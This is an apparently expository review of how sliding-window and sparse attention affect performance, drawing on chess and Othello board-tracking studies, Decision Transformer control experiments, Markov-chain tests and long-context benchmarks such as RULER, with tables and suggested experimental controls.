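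The experiment therefore restricts direct access to old moves, but information from them can still reach the prediction. To use an old rook move, the window model has to copy the move, or a position computed from it, into later tokens before a prediction depends on it. The full-attention model can look up the move when making that prediction. The gap between the two models measures how much worse a model does when it has to learn this relay from a given number of games. Measuring the loss from removing the old moves entirely would require another model that computes its predictions from only the last 50 tokens.

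Performer drops no tokens, so its losses come from inaccurate weights and say little about access to history.

The Reformer result looks like a training failure. Quadrupling the data from 50,000 to 200,000 games raised its legal-move accuracy by only 1.6 points, while the LSTM gained almost 20 and overtook it. Toshniwal mentions that the Reformer code in the software library was still a work in progress at the time. We therefore can't tell from this run whether hashing is bad at tracking chess pieces, though it may well be. The LSTM was also smaller than the transformer, so its deficit against the transformer combines the effects of size, architecture and having to store the position in a fixed-size state.

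### What belongs to the state

The state of a chess game includes more than the arrangement of the pieces, so a tester who checks only the arrangement will sometimes mark a correct answer wrong. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a rook on h1, with nothing between them. White has the right to castle only if neither piece has ever moved, and a rook that left h1 and came back looks the same as one that stayed. If the rook left and returned 30 moves ago, a window of 25 moves doesn't show it. Castling rights need only four yes-or-no entries, but a summary of the game without them isn't a Markovian state. The published scores probably barely test this, since after 51 moves most players have castled or lost the right.

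Earlier occurrences of a position can affect exact-move accuracy but not legal-move accuracy, since they don't change which squares a piece can legally reach. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, so someone who is winning will avoid repeating it. Predicting that player's move requires the positions since the last capture or pawn move, but not earlier ones, which can't recur.

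### Does success depend on the entire history?

In one sense, a transformer that reads chess games as move lists does depend on its whole history, because the early moves contain information that is nowhere else in the input. The experiment doesn't test that dependence, because its window model can still relay the information.

The results also don't support the stronger reading, that transformers need to attend directly to the whole game to track it. Performer reached 95.8% legal-move accuracy without exact attention, and the window model reached 86.0% with only 50,000 games. In the thesis, Toshniwal concludes more modestly that attending to the full history is useful for tracking the board. The data support this, most clearly at 50,000 games.

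Much of full attention's advantage may be that it learns from fewer games. The LSTM with 200,000 games did about as well as full attention with 50,000 (93.4% and 92.9%). A rough interpolation between full attention's results for 15,000 and 50,000 games suggests that it would need about 30,000 to match the window model trained on 50,000. If this is the main effect, the gaps should keep shrinking as the training set grows. Performer's gap does shrink, from 8.6 to 3.7 to 1.9 points. The only measurement that could confirm the trend for the window model appears to be a copying error.

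### Later tests on chess and Othello

The best later evidence comes from models that can't go back to distant moves. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained a transformer with full attention and three recent recurrent architectures on about 10 million games. After every move, the models had to give the complete position in 75 labels, covering the 64 squares, the side to move, castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. An answer counted as correct only if all 75 labels were right. The test included both human games and games of random legal moves cut to the same lengths, where familiar openings and typical positions help little.

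| Model | People, 2 layers | People, 6 layers | Random, 2 layers | Random, 6 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, full attention | 74.4 | 99.96 | 39.1 | 97.4 |
| SLiCE | 96.6 | 99.95 | 74.7 | 96.6 |
| Mamba-3 | 98.1 | 99.99 | 81.6 | 99.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.1 | 99.96 | 88.4 | 98.7 |

With two layers, all three recurrent models track games much better than the transformer. With six, the transformer catches up on games between people, but Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet still track random games better. So a model with a fixed-size state can track a chess game at least as well as one with full attention. But the training was much more favourable than in the older study, with 50 times as many games as its largest training set and the correct position as a label after every move. These results don't show how a recurrent model would compare if it learned only by predicting moves.

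The ranking also depends on game length and on what counts as the state. The random games average 328 moves when they aren't cut short, compared with 69 for games between people. On these long games, the six-layer Gated DeltaNet falls to 61.2%, below the transformer's 72.9%. But most of its errors are in the move counters, and without them it leads the transformer by 87.4% to 81.1%.

*Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, by HaileyStormC, compares a transformer and a Mamba model, each with 50 million parameters, trained only on lists of moves from the same games and with the same settings. The Mamba model won 74.9% of its games against a weak chess engine and the transformer won 71.2%. When the games began with 20 random moves, the rates fell to 45.6% and 42.4%. Winning takes more than tracking the board, but the similar drop gives no sign that Mamba, the recurrent model, tracked unfamiliar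 positions less reliably.

Othello is another hidden-state task when the input is a list of moves. Each move places a disc and flips some of the opponent's, but the list names only the square where the new disc goes. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), simple probes read each square's contents from a transformer's vectors, with accuracy rising from 90.9% in the lowest layer to over 99% in the upper ones. The probes worked best when classifying discs as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. Some attention heads attended only to one player's moves, which is consistent with the transformer working out the board from the move list at every turn.

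*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) shows attention maps for a similar eight-layer model. Heads in the early layers attend to moves throughout the game, while several in the later layers attend mostly to the last move or two. This suggests that a window might hurt performance only a little in the later layers but a lot in the early ones. Retraining with the window in only some layers would answer the question, which can't be settled from attention maps.

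The vectors of old tokens may hold useful information beyond the moves they record. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tests "myopic" training, in which errors on later predictions can't adjust the vectors of earlier tokens. The model can still attend to the whole game, but training doesn't push it to make earlier vectors useful for later predictions. On Othello, the myopic model learned less stably, performed worse in the end and represented the board much less clearly. Ordinary training therefore seems to make earlier vectors more useful to later tokens, and a cache that evicts them loses some of that added information as well as the moves.

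*RePAIR* (2026), a chess study, removed attention to distant steps, but its input showed the position at every step. Its model fills in missing positions from the positions around them. The model put some attention on positions beyond the nearest available one, although these were redundant. Another model trained without access to them did not do notably better, which suggests that the extra attention did little harm. We can't infer from this what would happen if the model had only the moves.

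No chess or Othello study seems to have repeated the original comparison with newer methods, such as learned block selection or a mix of window and full-attention layers. Toshniwal added the chess task to BIG-bench, a public collection of language-model tests, to encourage such work.

### Controls for repeating the test

- Define the state for the quantity that the model predicts, and score its parts separately. For legal moves, include castling and en passant rights. For players' choices or draws, include repetition.
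- Train a model on truncated input as well as one with a sliding window. If both see 50 tokens, the difference between them shows how much the window model gains by relaying older information.
- Compare the reach of the layers, $L(w-1)$, with the length of the history. In a 12-layer model, only a window of nine tokens or fewer would put the first move out of reach of every prompt that comes after at least 51 moves.
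- Train another full-attention model and another window model with the true position supplied at each step. If the window hurts by hiding the position, the gap in legal-move accuracy should nearly disappear. One token per square would overfill a 50-token window, so supply the position as a separate vector.
- Give all models the same games and the same labels. A label after every move teaches a model to keep the position up to date, so report results with and without such labels separately.
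- Match the models' sizes and tune each one equally. Walker and Lyons made 1,728 short training runs to choose settings for 16 combinations of architecture and size. If a model barely improves with four times as much data, check the code before blaming its attention.
- Train each model with several random seeds, and report the spread.
- Use enough prompts. At about 97% accuracy, it takes some 9,300 prompts to bring the standard error of a gap down to a quarter of a point, assuming independent errors. Compare the models prompt by prompt. If several prompts come from one game, resample whole games when computing the uncertainty, as Walker and Lyons do.
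- Sort the prompts by how long ago the piece last moved. Prompts that ask for a piece's location are best for this, because a legal destination also depends on other pieces. If the loss is just as large for pieces that moved within the window, lost access to their moves isn't the main cause.
- Test on random legal games, both at the training lengths and longer. Look for overlap with the training data too. Walker and Lyons found that 23% of the positions in their test games between people had also occurred in training, although the six-layer models still scored above 99.9% on the rest.
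- Score more than the top answer. R-precision shows whether the model knows all of a piece's legal moves. *Tracking World States with Language Models* proposes comparing the legal moves in the predicted position with those in the true one, which shows how much a mistake about the board matters for play.
- Increase the training data until the gap stops changing, or report how it changes. A gap at a single training size can't distinguish slower learning from a lasting limit.
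- Publish each model's answer to each prompt, and recompute the accuracies from the error counts before publishing the table.

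## Measuring the loss when each step shows the state: control tasks and Markov chains

Old chess moves contain information that appears nowhere else in the input. In a visible-state task, the latest step contains all or nearly all of the information the model needs, yet deleting the earlier steps often hurts performance. The state may be less visible than it looks, the earlier steps may show whose behaviour the model is predicting, or longer sequences may make training work better.

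### Control as sequence prediction

Most of the evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The aim is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. "Offline" means the learner can't try out actions and has only recordings of other agents, which may have acted badly.

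A model that simply copied the recordings would copy the bad play too. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, therefore label each step with its return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end of the episode:

$$\hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

Their model receives the last $K$ steps, each consisting of a return-to-go, a state and an action, and learns to predict the recorded action. To make it play well, the user sets the return-to-go to a high score at the start and subtracts each reward as it arrives. The model then predicts the actions of an agent that would go on to earn that score.

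In theory, $K=1$ is enough, because these tasks are Markov decision processes, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward. Chen and colleagues tested this on four Atari games. Each state was a stack of the last four video frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and a professional player is 100, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

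| Game | One step | 30 steps (50 for Pong) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 73.9 ± 10 | 267.5 ± 97.5 |
| Pong | 2.5 ± 0.2 | 106.1 ± 8.1 |
| Qbert | 13.6 ± 11.3 | 15.1 ± 11.4 |
| Seaquest | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 2.5 ± 0.4 |

Qbert shows no clear difference. In the other games, the loss is much larger than the variation between runs. Even on Breakout, where scores vary widely, the gap of 194 points is more than three standard errors. The one-step model scores little better than random play on Pong. Its 2.5 corresponds to a game score of about −20, and random play gets −21.

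Chen and colleagues also trained the same network with its full context but without the return-to-go, or target score. It scored 138.9 on Breakout, 85.2 on Pong, 17.3 on Qbert and 2.1 on Seaquest, more than the one-step model in every game. Removing the history therefore hurt performance more than removing the target score, even though conditioning on that target was the method's main idea.

### What the earlier steps could add

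Chen and colleagues suggest that the history lets the model identify which policy produced the actions. Suppose half the recordings come from a novice who picks at random between two actions, and half from an expert who picks the better one 90% of the time. Given only the current screen, the best prediction is a 70% chance that the player picks the better action. But if nine of the last ten actions were the better ones, the odds are about 40 to 1 that the expert is playing, and the prediction rises to 89%.

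The Atari recordings do mix players in this way, because they come from different stages in the training of DQN, an early game-playing agent. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, describe them as 50 buffers, the first from a naive agent and the last from an expert. DQN chose each action from the last four frames. If it had stopped learning, earlier frames could have helped to predict its actions only by changing how likely each action was to lead to the requested return.

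They might do that, because four frames span only a fraction of a second and aren't quite the full state. They can't show, for example, how long ago an enemy left the screen. The games were also recorded with "sticky actions", meaning the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so what happens next depends partly on the previous action, which the one-step model doesn't receive.

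Training also differs, which Chen and colleagues don't discuss. The model learns from its error at every step of a window, so a batch of 128 windows gives 3,840 predictions when $K=30$ but only 128 when $K=1$. Neighbouring steps are so alike that 30 times as many predictions help much less than 30 times as much, but the extra ones probably still help. The Pong result fits this. A model that couldn't tell the novice from the expert would presumably still play somewhat better than at random, so the one-step model may just have trained badly.

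With only two context lengths, the experiment also can't show whether the model needed 30 steps or would have done as well with two.

### A filter that covers two steps

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decision ConvFormer* that attention is poorly suited to such data. When they trained a Decision Transformer on recordings of a simulated one-legged robot, its attention spread over all 20 steps of context. They then replaced the computed attention weights with a single table of weights that was learned directly and was the same for every input. The learned weights concentrated on the most recent steps, and the score rose considerably.

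Each layer of their own model mixes tokens with a fixed filter six tokens long, enough to cover a return-to-go, a state and an action from each of two steps. These filters have about 4% as many parameters as the Decision Transformer's attention. On eight Atari games the model averaged 86.2, against 62.2 for the Decision Transformer, although Breakout accounts for more than half of the difference.

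If two steps are enough, the Decision Transformer should do well with a context of two. Kim and colleagues tried this on three simulated robots. Each state lists joint positions and velocities, and an expert policy scores 100.

| Robot | Decision Transformer, 20 steps | 8 steps | 2 steps | Decision ConvFormer, 8 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 77.0 | 74.8 | 72.5 | 93.4 |
| Walker | 73.4 | 72.5 | 71.6 | 77.9 |
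| HalfCheetah | 39.8 | 39.3 | 39.4 | 42.2 |

Shortening the context made the Decision Transformer slightly worse on two robots. It made almost no difference on HalfCheetah, where the model still scored 39.5 with attention removed altogether.

These results are compatible because truncating a Decision Transformer's input to two steps removes everything older, while Decision ConvFormer's filter acts as a sliding window in each layer and can relay older information from layer to layer. Each layer reaches five tokens back, so the three layers of the robot models reach 15 tokens, or five steps. The six layers of the Atari models could reach 30 tokens, more than their whole context of eight steps. Decision ConvFormer therefore shows that mixing neighbouring steps works well, but not that two steps of history are enough.

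The fixed filter also has less to learn. Attention must learn from the data which steps matter, and cutting its context to two steps doesn't give it the filter's built-in preference. The benefit of this preference depends on other settings. On one hopper dataset, Decision ConvFormer led by 24 points with 256-entry vectors but by only 7 with 128-entry vectors.

Another of their experiments suggests that long windows help training even when the model can't use the old steps. With a filter of three tokens, three layers reach only six tokens (two steps) back, so earlier steps can't affect the prediction. Lengthening the context from 8 to 20 steps still raised the hopper score from 83.5 to 90.1, perhaps because each training window contained two and a half times as many predictions. Kim and colleagues averaged these scores over five runs without giving the spread, so part of the gain could be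 chance. With the context held at 20 steps, a ten-step filter scored no better than a six-token one (93.5 against 94.2).

The evidence that more distant history helped on Atari is weak. A hybrid model, which used attention over 30 or 50 steps in its last layer and filters in the others, averaged 94.7 instead of 86.2. Nearly all of that gain came from Breakout, where the hybrid's standard deviation was 105 points.

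### Sweeping the context length

Bhargava and colleagues varied the Decision Transformer's context more finely. On Atari, the average score was highest at 64 steps. On the simulated robots, contexts longer than one step did not help on average, but the effect differed between robots. This table shows scores for two kinds of recording, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Robot and data | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps | 70 steps |
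| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, medium | 67.6 (3.3) | 81.6 (10.2) | 83.1 (5.3) | 83.8 (0.0) |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 80.1 (1.1) | 91.4 (3.9) | 88.0 (2.3) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| Walker, medium | 75.4 (1.3) | 75.8 (0.2) | 72.5 (0.7) | 74.0 (2.7) |
| Walker, medium-replay | 69.7 (2.2) | 68.7 (1.4) | 64.6 (5.2) | 63.5 (2.5) |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.7 (0.0) | 42.7 (0.1) | 42.7 (0.0) | 42.5 (0.1) |
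| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 37.0 (0.2) | 35.7 (0.1) | 35.4 (0.5) | 36.6 (1.4) |

The two kinds of data allow a rough test of the hypothesis that history helps by identifying the policy. A single, partially trained policy produced the medium data, while the medium-replay data record an agent as it learned, so under this hypothesis longer contexts should help mainly on medium-replay. But with longer contexts, the Hopper score rose by 16 points on medium and by 10 on medium-replay, and the Walker score fell on medium-replay.

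So the Hopper gain on medium data needs another explanation. The longer window probably doesn't help by supplying missing information, since each state already includes the velocities. The gain could instead come from better training, since a 70-step window contains seven times as many predictions as a 10-step window, or from chance differences between training runs. This argument doesn't apply to Atari, where the states are less complete and the recorded agent improved far more.

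Bhargava and colleagues came close to testing this directly on Atari. They drew four samples from the DQN recordings, one from all 50 buffers and the others from the last 11, 6 or 2. If a long context helps by identifying the policy, it should help most on the first sample and least on the last. But the published curve averages over all four samples, so it can't show this. They attribute the decline at very long contexts to overfitting, meaning the model memorised particular recordings.

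### Training on history and running on history

All these experiments change the training context and the test context together. In *CroSTAta*, Minelli, Turrisi and colleagues (2025) varied them separately on simulated robot arms that learned from demonstrations. The input was camera images and joint positions, without velocities, and an arm sometimes blocked the camera's view, so each step showed nearly all of the state but not the whole of it.

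A transformer with a modified attention mechanism was trained on 15 past steps, then run with fewer. Its success rate on a peg-insertion task fell only modestly as the history shrank, and on a cube-stacking task it sometimes rose. Models trained from the start on shorter histories did substantially worse, especially those with one or three past steps. On these tasks, a long history seems to have been more useful during training than when the robot was choosing its actions.

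Minelli and colleagues trained the models with history differently from the one without, which complicates the comparison. To make the models use their memory, they hid the camera images for several consecutive steps at a time, and they suspect that this removed too much from sequences that were already short. They hid no images from the model with no history, and it did better than the models with one or three past steps. A fair comparison would train all the models without hiding images.

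The long-history model may have handled short histories well because its training included them. In a training window of 16 steps, the first prediction has no history, the second has one past step, and so on. The Decision Transformer is trained the same way. With 128 windows of 30 steps, each batch contains 128 predictions made without any history, as many as in a full batch for the one-step model. Running the 30-step Atari model on one step would therefore be an easy and informative test, but Chen and colleagues report only models trained and run with the same context length.

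More history can hurt a model's performance even when the model has trained on it. In the robot experiments, ordinary transformers given the full history sometimes did worse than one given no history. On one hopper dataset, Kim and colleagues found that removing past actions from the input raised Decision ConvFormer's score from 88.7 to 94.2 and the Decision Transformer's from 82.2 to 85.6.

### When a narrower window learns better

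The clearest case of harm from full attention comes from a much simpler task. *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers to predict sequences of 0s and 1s from a Markov chain with the same probabilities in every sequence. In one chain, a 0 is followed by a 1 with probability 0.2, and a 1 by a 0 with probability 0.3. The current symbol is the whole state. A one-layer transformer learned these probabilities and effectively ignored the past, and attention contributed only about 1% of the resulting vector's size.

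They then made the next symbol depend on the one before the current symbol, with the same probabilities. The state is now the last two symbols, and the model only needs to attend one position back. With full attention, it never learned to do this. It predicted a 1 with probability 0.4, the overall share of 1s, whatever the sequence. Its loss was therefore 0.97 bits per symbol, when 0.79 was possible. Neither a search over training settings nor extra layers solved the problem.

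Restricting attention to a window of up to about 50 symbols let a one-layer model learn the correct probabilities, but with a window of 100 it again predicted 0.4. Deeper models needed narrower windows. Chains that depended on symbols further back showed the same pattern, with about the same maximum window.

Training failed to find a solution that full attention can represent, in which a head puts nearly all its weight on the previous position. Missing information can't be the cause, since full attention includes everything in the window. One plausible reason for the failure is that attention is spread almost evenly before training, so the one useful symbol gets about 2% of the weight in a window of 50 but only 0.1% among 1,000. The training signal for increasing that weight is then correspondingly weak. Transformers trained on ordinary text routinely learn to attend to the previous token,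 so this failure doesn't carry over to them directly, but it shows that a gain from restricting attention can have nothing to do with the information in the old steps.

A later attempt to use this effect in control had mixed results. *Learning to Focus* (De Dios Allegue, He and Oliehoek, 2025) tested two changes to attention in UniZero, an agent that plans by using a transformer to predict the next state and reward. Each version was trained on 26 Atari games for 100,000 steps per game. One learned a separate cutoff for each attention head, which could not attend to steps further back. The other learned a smooth weighting that favored steps at a certain distance without excluding any. On a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for a human, the smooth weighting raised the mean score from 0.13 to 0.23 and scored higher than the original UniZero in 19 games. The hard cutoffs gave no consistent gain,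 and on Breakout they lowered the raw score from 3.7 to 0.8.

De Dios Allegue and colleagues conclude that hard cutoffs are difficult to learn reliably, because the model often drops useful steps or keeps irrelevant ones. But all the scores are low, and on Crazy Climber both the original and the smooth version did worse than random play, so the gain may partly reflect a weak starting point. The experiment also didn't include a fixed window like the one that worked for the Markov chains.

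### Separating the explanations

A single comparison of long and short contexts can't distinguish these causes. A tester can start by training models at several context lengths, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, and running each at every length up to its own. If the 32-step model does well when given only one step but the model trained on one step does badly, the current step contains enough information and the problem lies in training.

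If the 32-step model does badly when given only one step, the result is harder to interpret, because a model can learn to rely on steps it doesn't need. Kim and colleagues ran Decision ConvFormer on hopper data with all past states replaced by zeros and the current state intact, and its score fell by more than 40%. The current state should have been enough, but the model had not been trained on histories of zeros, so at least part of the drop is probably mismatch loss.

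The changes below help identify why models trained on long contexts do better than models trained on one step. "Gap" means this advantage.

| Change in training and at test | If information is missing | If history identifies the policy | If long windows help training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use recordings of one fixed policy | Gap remains | Gap closes | Gap remains |
| Tell the model which policy it is predicting | Gap remains | Gap closes | Gap remains |
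| Add the suspected missing variable, such as velocity, to each step | Gap closes | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Replace old steps with steps from another episode by the same policy | Gap closes | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Give the one-step model full-length windows, but let each step attend only to itself | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap closes |

Several causes can operate at once, and then a single change will close only part of the gap. The single policy has to be fixed, because a recording of one agent that is still learning contains many policies. For the last change, the long-context and one-step models make the same number of predictions per batch, so any remaining gap comes from what the earlier steps contain or how attention uses them.

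Shuffling the old steps is a finer test than replacing them. If each action stays with its state, a shuffled history still shows how well the player plays, but not the order of events. A model that uses history to identify the policy should lose little, while one that infers velocity from successive positions should lose a lot. Again, the steps have to be shuffled in training as well as at test. The returns-to-go also need care, because replacing or shuffling them can reveal that the history has been altered.

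When a narrower window lowers the loss, the tester can train a model with that window and then continue training it with full attention. If the loss stays low, full attention can represent the solution, but the original full-attention training failed to find it. If the loss rises again, the wider window itself is the cause, for example through overfitting.

It also helps to measure both how well the model plays and how well it predicts actions in recordings it hasn't trained on. During play, the history consists of the model's own actions, so one early mistake can make that history resemble a novice's and lead to more mistakes. Two models that predict recorded actions almost equally well can therefore get very different scores. Such a comparison also needs many more than three runs, since the standard deviation on Breakout was 97.5 over three.

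## Measuring the loss in long-context language models

A program can supply the true state of a chess game but not of ordinary text, so a tester has to compare the model with a restricted version of itself. Most methods in this section are training-free, meaning they restrict a model already trained with full attention. Part of the measured loss may therefore be mismatch loss.

### The procedure

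1. Fix the model, the prompts and the software, and run full attention in the same software. "Full attention" here means the model as released, which may already restrict some layers. In Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, five layers in six have a window of 1,024 tokens.
2. Fix the budget, then measure how much the method actually kept. Song, Wei and Peng (2026), in *RBS-Attention*, tested MInference, an established method, on a benchmark where full attention scored 89.5. MInference scored 88.6, but by their estimate it kept 84% of all query-key pairs. Their own method got the same score with 31%.
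3. Vary the length of the text and the sparsity together. Sparsity is the share of query-key pairs that the method skips, so 95% sparsity leaves one pair in twenty. A fixed number of tokens is a shrinking share of a growing text, so a result at one length says little about another.
4. Restrict reading and generating separately before restricting both. While the model reads a prompt, a method has to choose keys for thousands of queries at once. During generation it chooses for one query at a time and can afford to be more precise. Ask for answers of some length, too. If the model reads with full attention and then answers in one word, the restriction has hardly been in force.
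5. Score each task separately, on the same items for both versions, and report the loss on the worst task next to the mean loss.
6. Estimate the noise. With 100 items and an accuracy of 90%, one score has a standard error of 3 points. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* describes a method that groups similar keys into blocks, starting from a random choice. Changing the random seed moved the accuracy on two retrieval tasks by only a point or two, but up to 8% of the items switched between right and wrong.

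### What each kind of task demands

Most of these studies use RULER, a benchmark from Nvidia (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024). Programs generate its items at any length, so the same task can run at 4,000 tokens and at 128,000. In the simplest items, a long series of essays contains one planted sentence (the "needle"), such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345." The prompt ends by asking for that number, and the model gets the point if its output contains 12345.

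To answer, the model has to give enough weight to one short passage. A very small budget is enough if the selector finds that passage. Finding it is harder in the "multi-key" items, which also contain distractor needles, such as a magic number for the key "large-model". In the hardest version, the rest of the text consists entirely of these distractors, whose keys are probably very similar.

Other items require several numbers at once, so the method has to keep all of them. A method that keeps each of four facts 95% of the time, independently, keeps all four only 81% of the time.

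In aggregation tasks, the relevant information is spread over the whole text. In RULER's common-words task, for example, the model must find the most frequent words in a long list. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which ten words appear 30 times each and all the others appear three times. A random half of this list would almost always be enough to identify the ten, since each would still appear about 15 times and no other word more than three. So if a method fails this task at 50% sparsity, the cause is probably its choice of tokens or mismatch. At 95% sparsity, lost information can also cause failure, because each common word has a 21% chance of being absent from a random twentieth of the list.

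Tracing requires several steps. A RULER item might contain "VAR X1 = 12345" and, thousands of tokens later, "VAR X2 = X1", and the model has to list every variable with the value 12345. The second line doesn't contain that number, so a selector that picks tokens resembling the question will miss it. The model has to connect the two lines while reading, or find the first line and then search for X1.

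RULER doesn't test long generation. In this setting, the prompt may be short, but the model writes thousands of tokens, so most of its history is its own output. An error in one step can affect all later steps through the cache.

### The Sparse Frontier

Nawrot and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of training-free methods, covering more than 7,000 combinations of model, task, length, method and sparsity. They tested nine models with 4 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, at sparsities up to 95%. They ran all six methods at 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens they ran only Vertical-Slash and Quest, and they left out Gemma because it scored close to zero at that length.

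| Method | Restricts | How it chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical-Slash | Reading | Some tokens that all queries share, plus tokens at certain distances from each query |
| FlexPrefill | Reading | The same, with a budget that varies between heads |
| Block-Sparse | Reading | Blocks of 16 keys, chosen separately for each block of queries |
| SnapKV | Generating | Evicts prompt tokens that got little attention from the end of the prompt |
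| Ada-SnapKV | Generating | The same, with a budget that varies between heads |
| Quest | Generating | Keeps the whole cache and picks pages of 16 tokens for each new token |

Four of the nine tasks come from RULER or adapt it. Two consist of multiple-choice questions about one document among many. Nawrot and colleagues based the other three on generated stories in which a traveller visits a new city in each chapter and trades goods. In these tasks, the model has to answer 16 questions about particular chapters, find the three chapters in which the traveller buys nothing, or name the item acquired just before a given one.

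The tasks fail in a clear order:

| What the task requires | Tasks | Where accuracy falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer from one document | QuALITY, TOEFL, SQuAD | Little loss even at 95% sparsity |
| Several separate facts | RULER retrieval, story questions | 80% to 90% |
| The whole text, or a chain of facts | Common words, variable tracking, chapters without purchases, previous item | 50% to 67% for some methods |

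Neither way of restricting attention in the reading stage was best on every task. Vertical-Slash did well at retrieval, where a few tokens matter to all queries. Block-Sparse did better on variable tracking and on the task about chapters without purchases. This makes sense because each line or chapter may need different earlier tokens, and Vertical-Slash makes all queries share most of theirs. During generation, Quest was the most reliable method and tolerated the highest sparsity. It had more trouble with RULER's random strings, and Ada-SnapKV, which picks single tokens, did better on them.

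The two eviction methods generally did worse than Quest, even though the test setup favored them. The prompts stated the question both before and after the text, and SnapKV chose what to keep based on the attention of the last 256 tokens, which usually included the question. A system that compresses a document before anyone has asked about it would probably lose more.

Longer texts tolerated more sparsity. When methods kept one pair in twenty, the average score fell by about 33% at 16,000 tokens, 26% at 32,000 and 20% at 64,000. To hold the loss at about 20%, a method had to keep a tenth of a 16,000-token text, a fifteenth of a 32,000-token text and a twentieth of a 64,000-token text, or about 1,600, 2,200 and 3,300 tokens. A text four times as long therefore needed only about twice as many tokens kept. Nawrot and colleagues suggest that new information becomes rarer as a text goes on. Another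 possible reason is that the models already fail many of the hard items at 64,000 tokens with full attention, so the items they could still lose to sparsity are mostly easy.

### When a larger sparse model beats a smaller full one

The computation saved by sparse attention can be used to run a larger model. Nawrot and colleagues plotted each Qwen model's average score against the computation it used at 128,000 tokens, and every configuration on the best trade-off curve was highly sparse. For reading the input, the best configurations skipped 80% to 93% of token pairs, while skipping 95% was too much. For generating text, skipping even 95% was better than switching to a smaller model with full attention.

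The advantage depends on how much of the total work is attention. At 16,000 tokens, attention makes up 40% of the arithmetic of reading, so computing only a fifth of it reduces the total arithmetic by a factor of 1.5. At 128,000 tokens, attention's share is 80% and the reduction is 2.8-fold. For generation, the advantage also depends on the number of simultaneous users, which is 64 in the plots. For a single user at 128,000 tokens, the cache accounts for only 35% of the memory reads, and reading a fifth of it reduces total memory reads by a factor of about 1.4. Gemma 3's windows already avoid much of the work of attention, and for reading, its larger sparse models always needed more arithmetic than the smaller full ones.

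Equal cost in this comparison doesn't mean equal hardware either. The larger model's weights need more memory, and Quest keeps the whole cache.

*Coarse Semantic Blocks* supports the main result with measured times. It compares two Qwen3.5 models on five of RULER's harder tasks. In the sparse version, each query can select a sixteenth of the text, plus some recent tokens.

| Model | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
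| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion parameters, full attention | 87.3 | 84.7 | 82.8 | 63.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, sparse | 86.8 | 82.7 | 81.8 | 55.2 |
| 2 billion parameters, full attention | 85.9 | 77.7 | 66.5 | 48.9 |

At 512,000 tokens, the larger sparse model is 15 points better than the smaller full one and takes about as long to process the prompt. At a million tokens it is faster, taking 49 seconds against 56. At 128,000 tokens the two models differ by less than a point, so the smaller one may well be the better choice.

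The model with the best average can still be the wrong choice for a particular task. On RULER retrieval and the story questions, which every Qwen model could do almost perfectly, the largest model lost 20 points at 95% sparsity and the smallest lost 50. On variable tracking and finding the chapters without purchases, the largest lost 21 points and the smallest only 3. The largest model started from a higher score on these tasks, but it also lost a larger share of that score. Nawrot and colleagues think that sparsity lowers a model's effective capacity, which hurts most on tasks that already use all of it.

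### Why some losses are small and others large

On Qwen3-32B, Song and colleagues' method scored 88.65 on RULER, averaged over lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, while full attention scored 89.52. In Ruiz Williams's retrieval test, restricting each attention head of Qwen2-0.5B to 97 positions reduced its successes from 27 out of 45 to 8. That drop is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The two results can both be right because they come from different models, methods and tests.

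Much of the difference comes from the budget. At 128,000 tokens, Song and colleagues kept about 6% of the query-key pairs, or some 4,000 keys for an average query. Their own method does badly when they cut the budget far enough, as it did on a related model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 128,000 tokens:

| Query-key pairs kept | RULER score |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 89.7 |
| 11.0% | 88.4 |
| 5.3% | 80.3 |
| 2.0% | 70.5 |
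| 1.8% | 60.4 |

Ruiz Williams's texts had 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, so 97 positions were 1% to 5% of each text. The first token and the latest 64 took up 65 of those positions, which left the selector only 32 for everything in between.

It also ranked blocks by their average key, which can hide a single relevant token. To measure how common this problem is, Song and colleagues sorted blocks by how far their keys stray from the average. The most scattered fifth contained 39.5% of the blocks that mattered most to full attention. Their method ranks such blocks higher by adding a bonus for scatter. In a direct comparison at equal budgets, this scored 3 points more than ranking by the average alone, but with only 130 items the difference could be chance.

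The two scores also measure different things. Ruiz Williams's score is for one task, which the model fails if it misses a single block, and the small model scored only 60% on it even with full attention. Song and colleagues restrict attention only in the reading stage and average over many tasks and lengths. Within that average, the loss was oddly larger at 4,000 tokens (2.2 points), where the method kept about 73% of the pairs, than at 128,000 (0.1 points), where it kept 6%.

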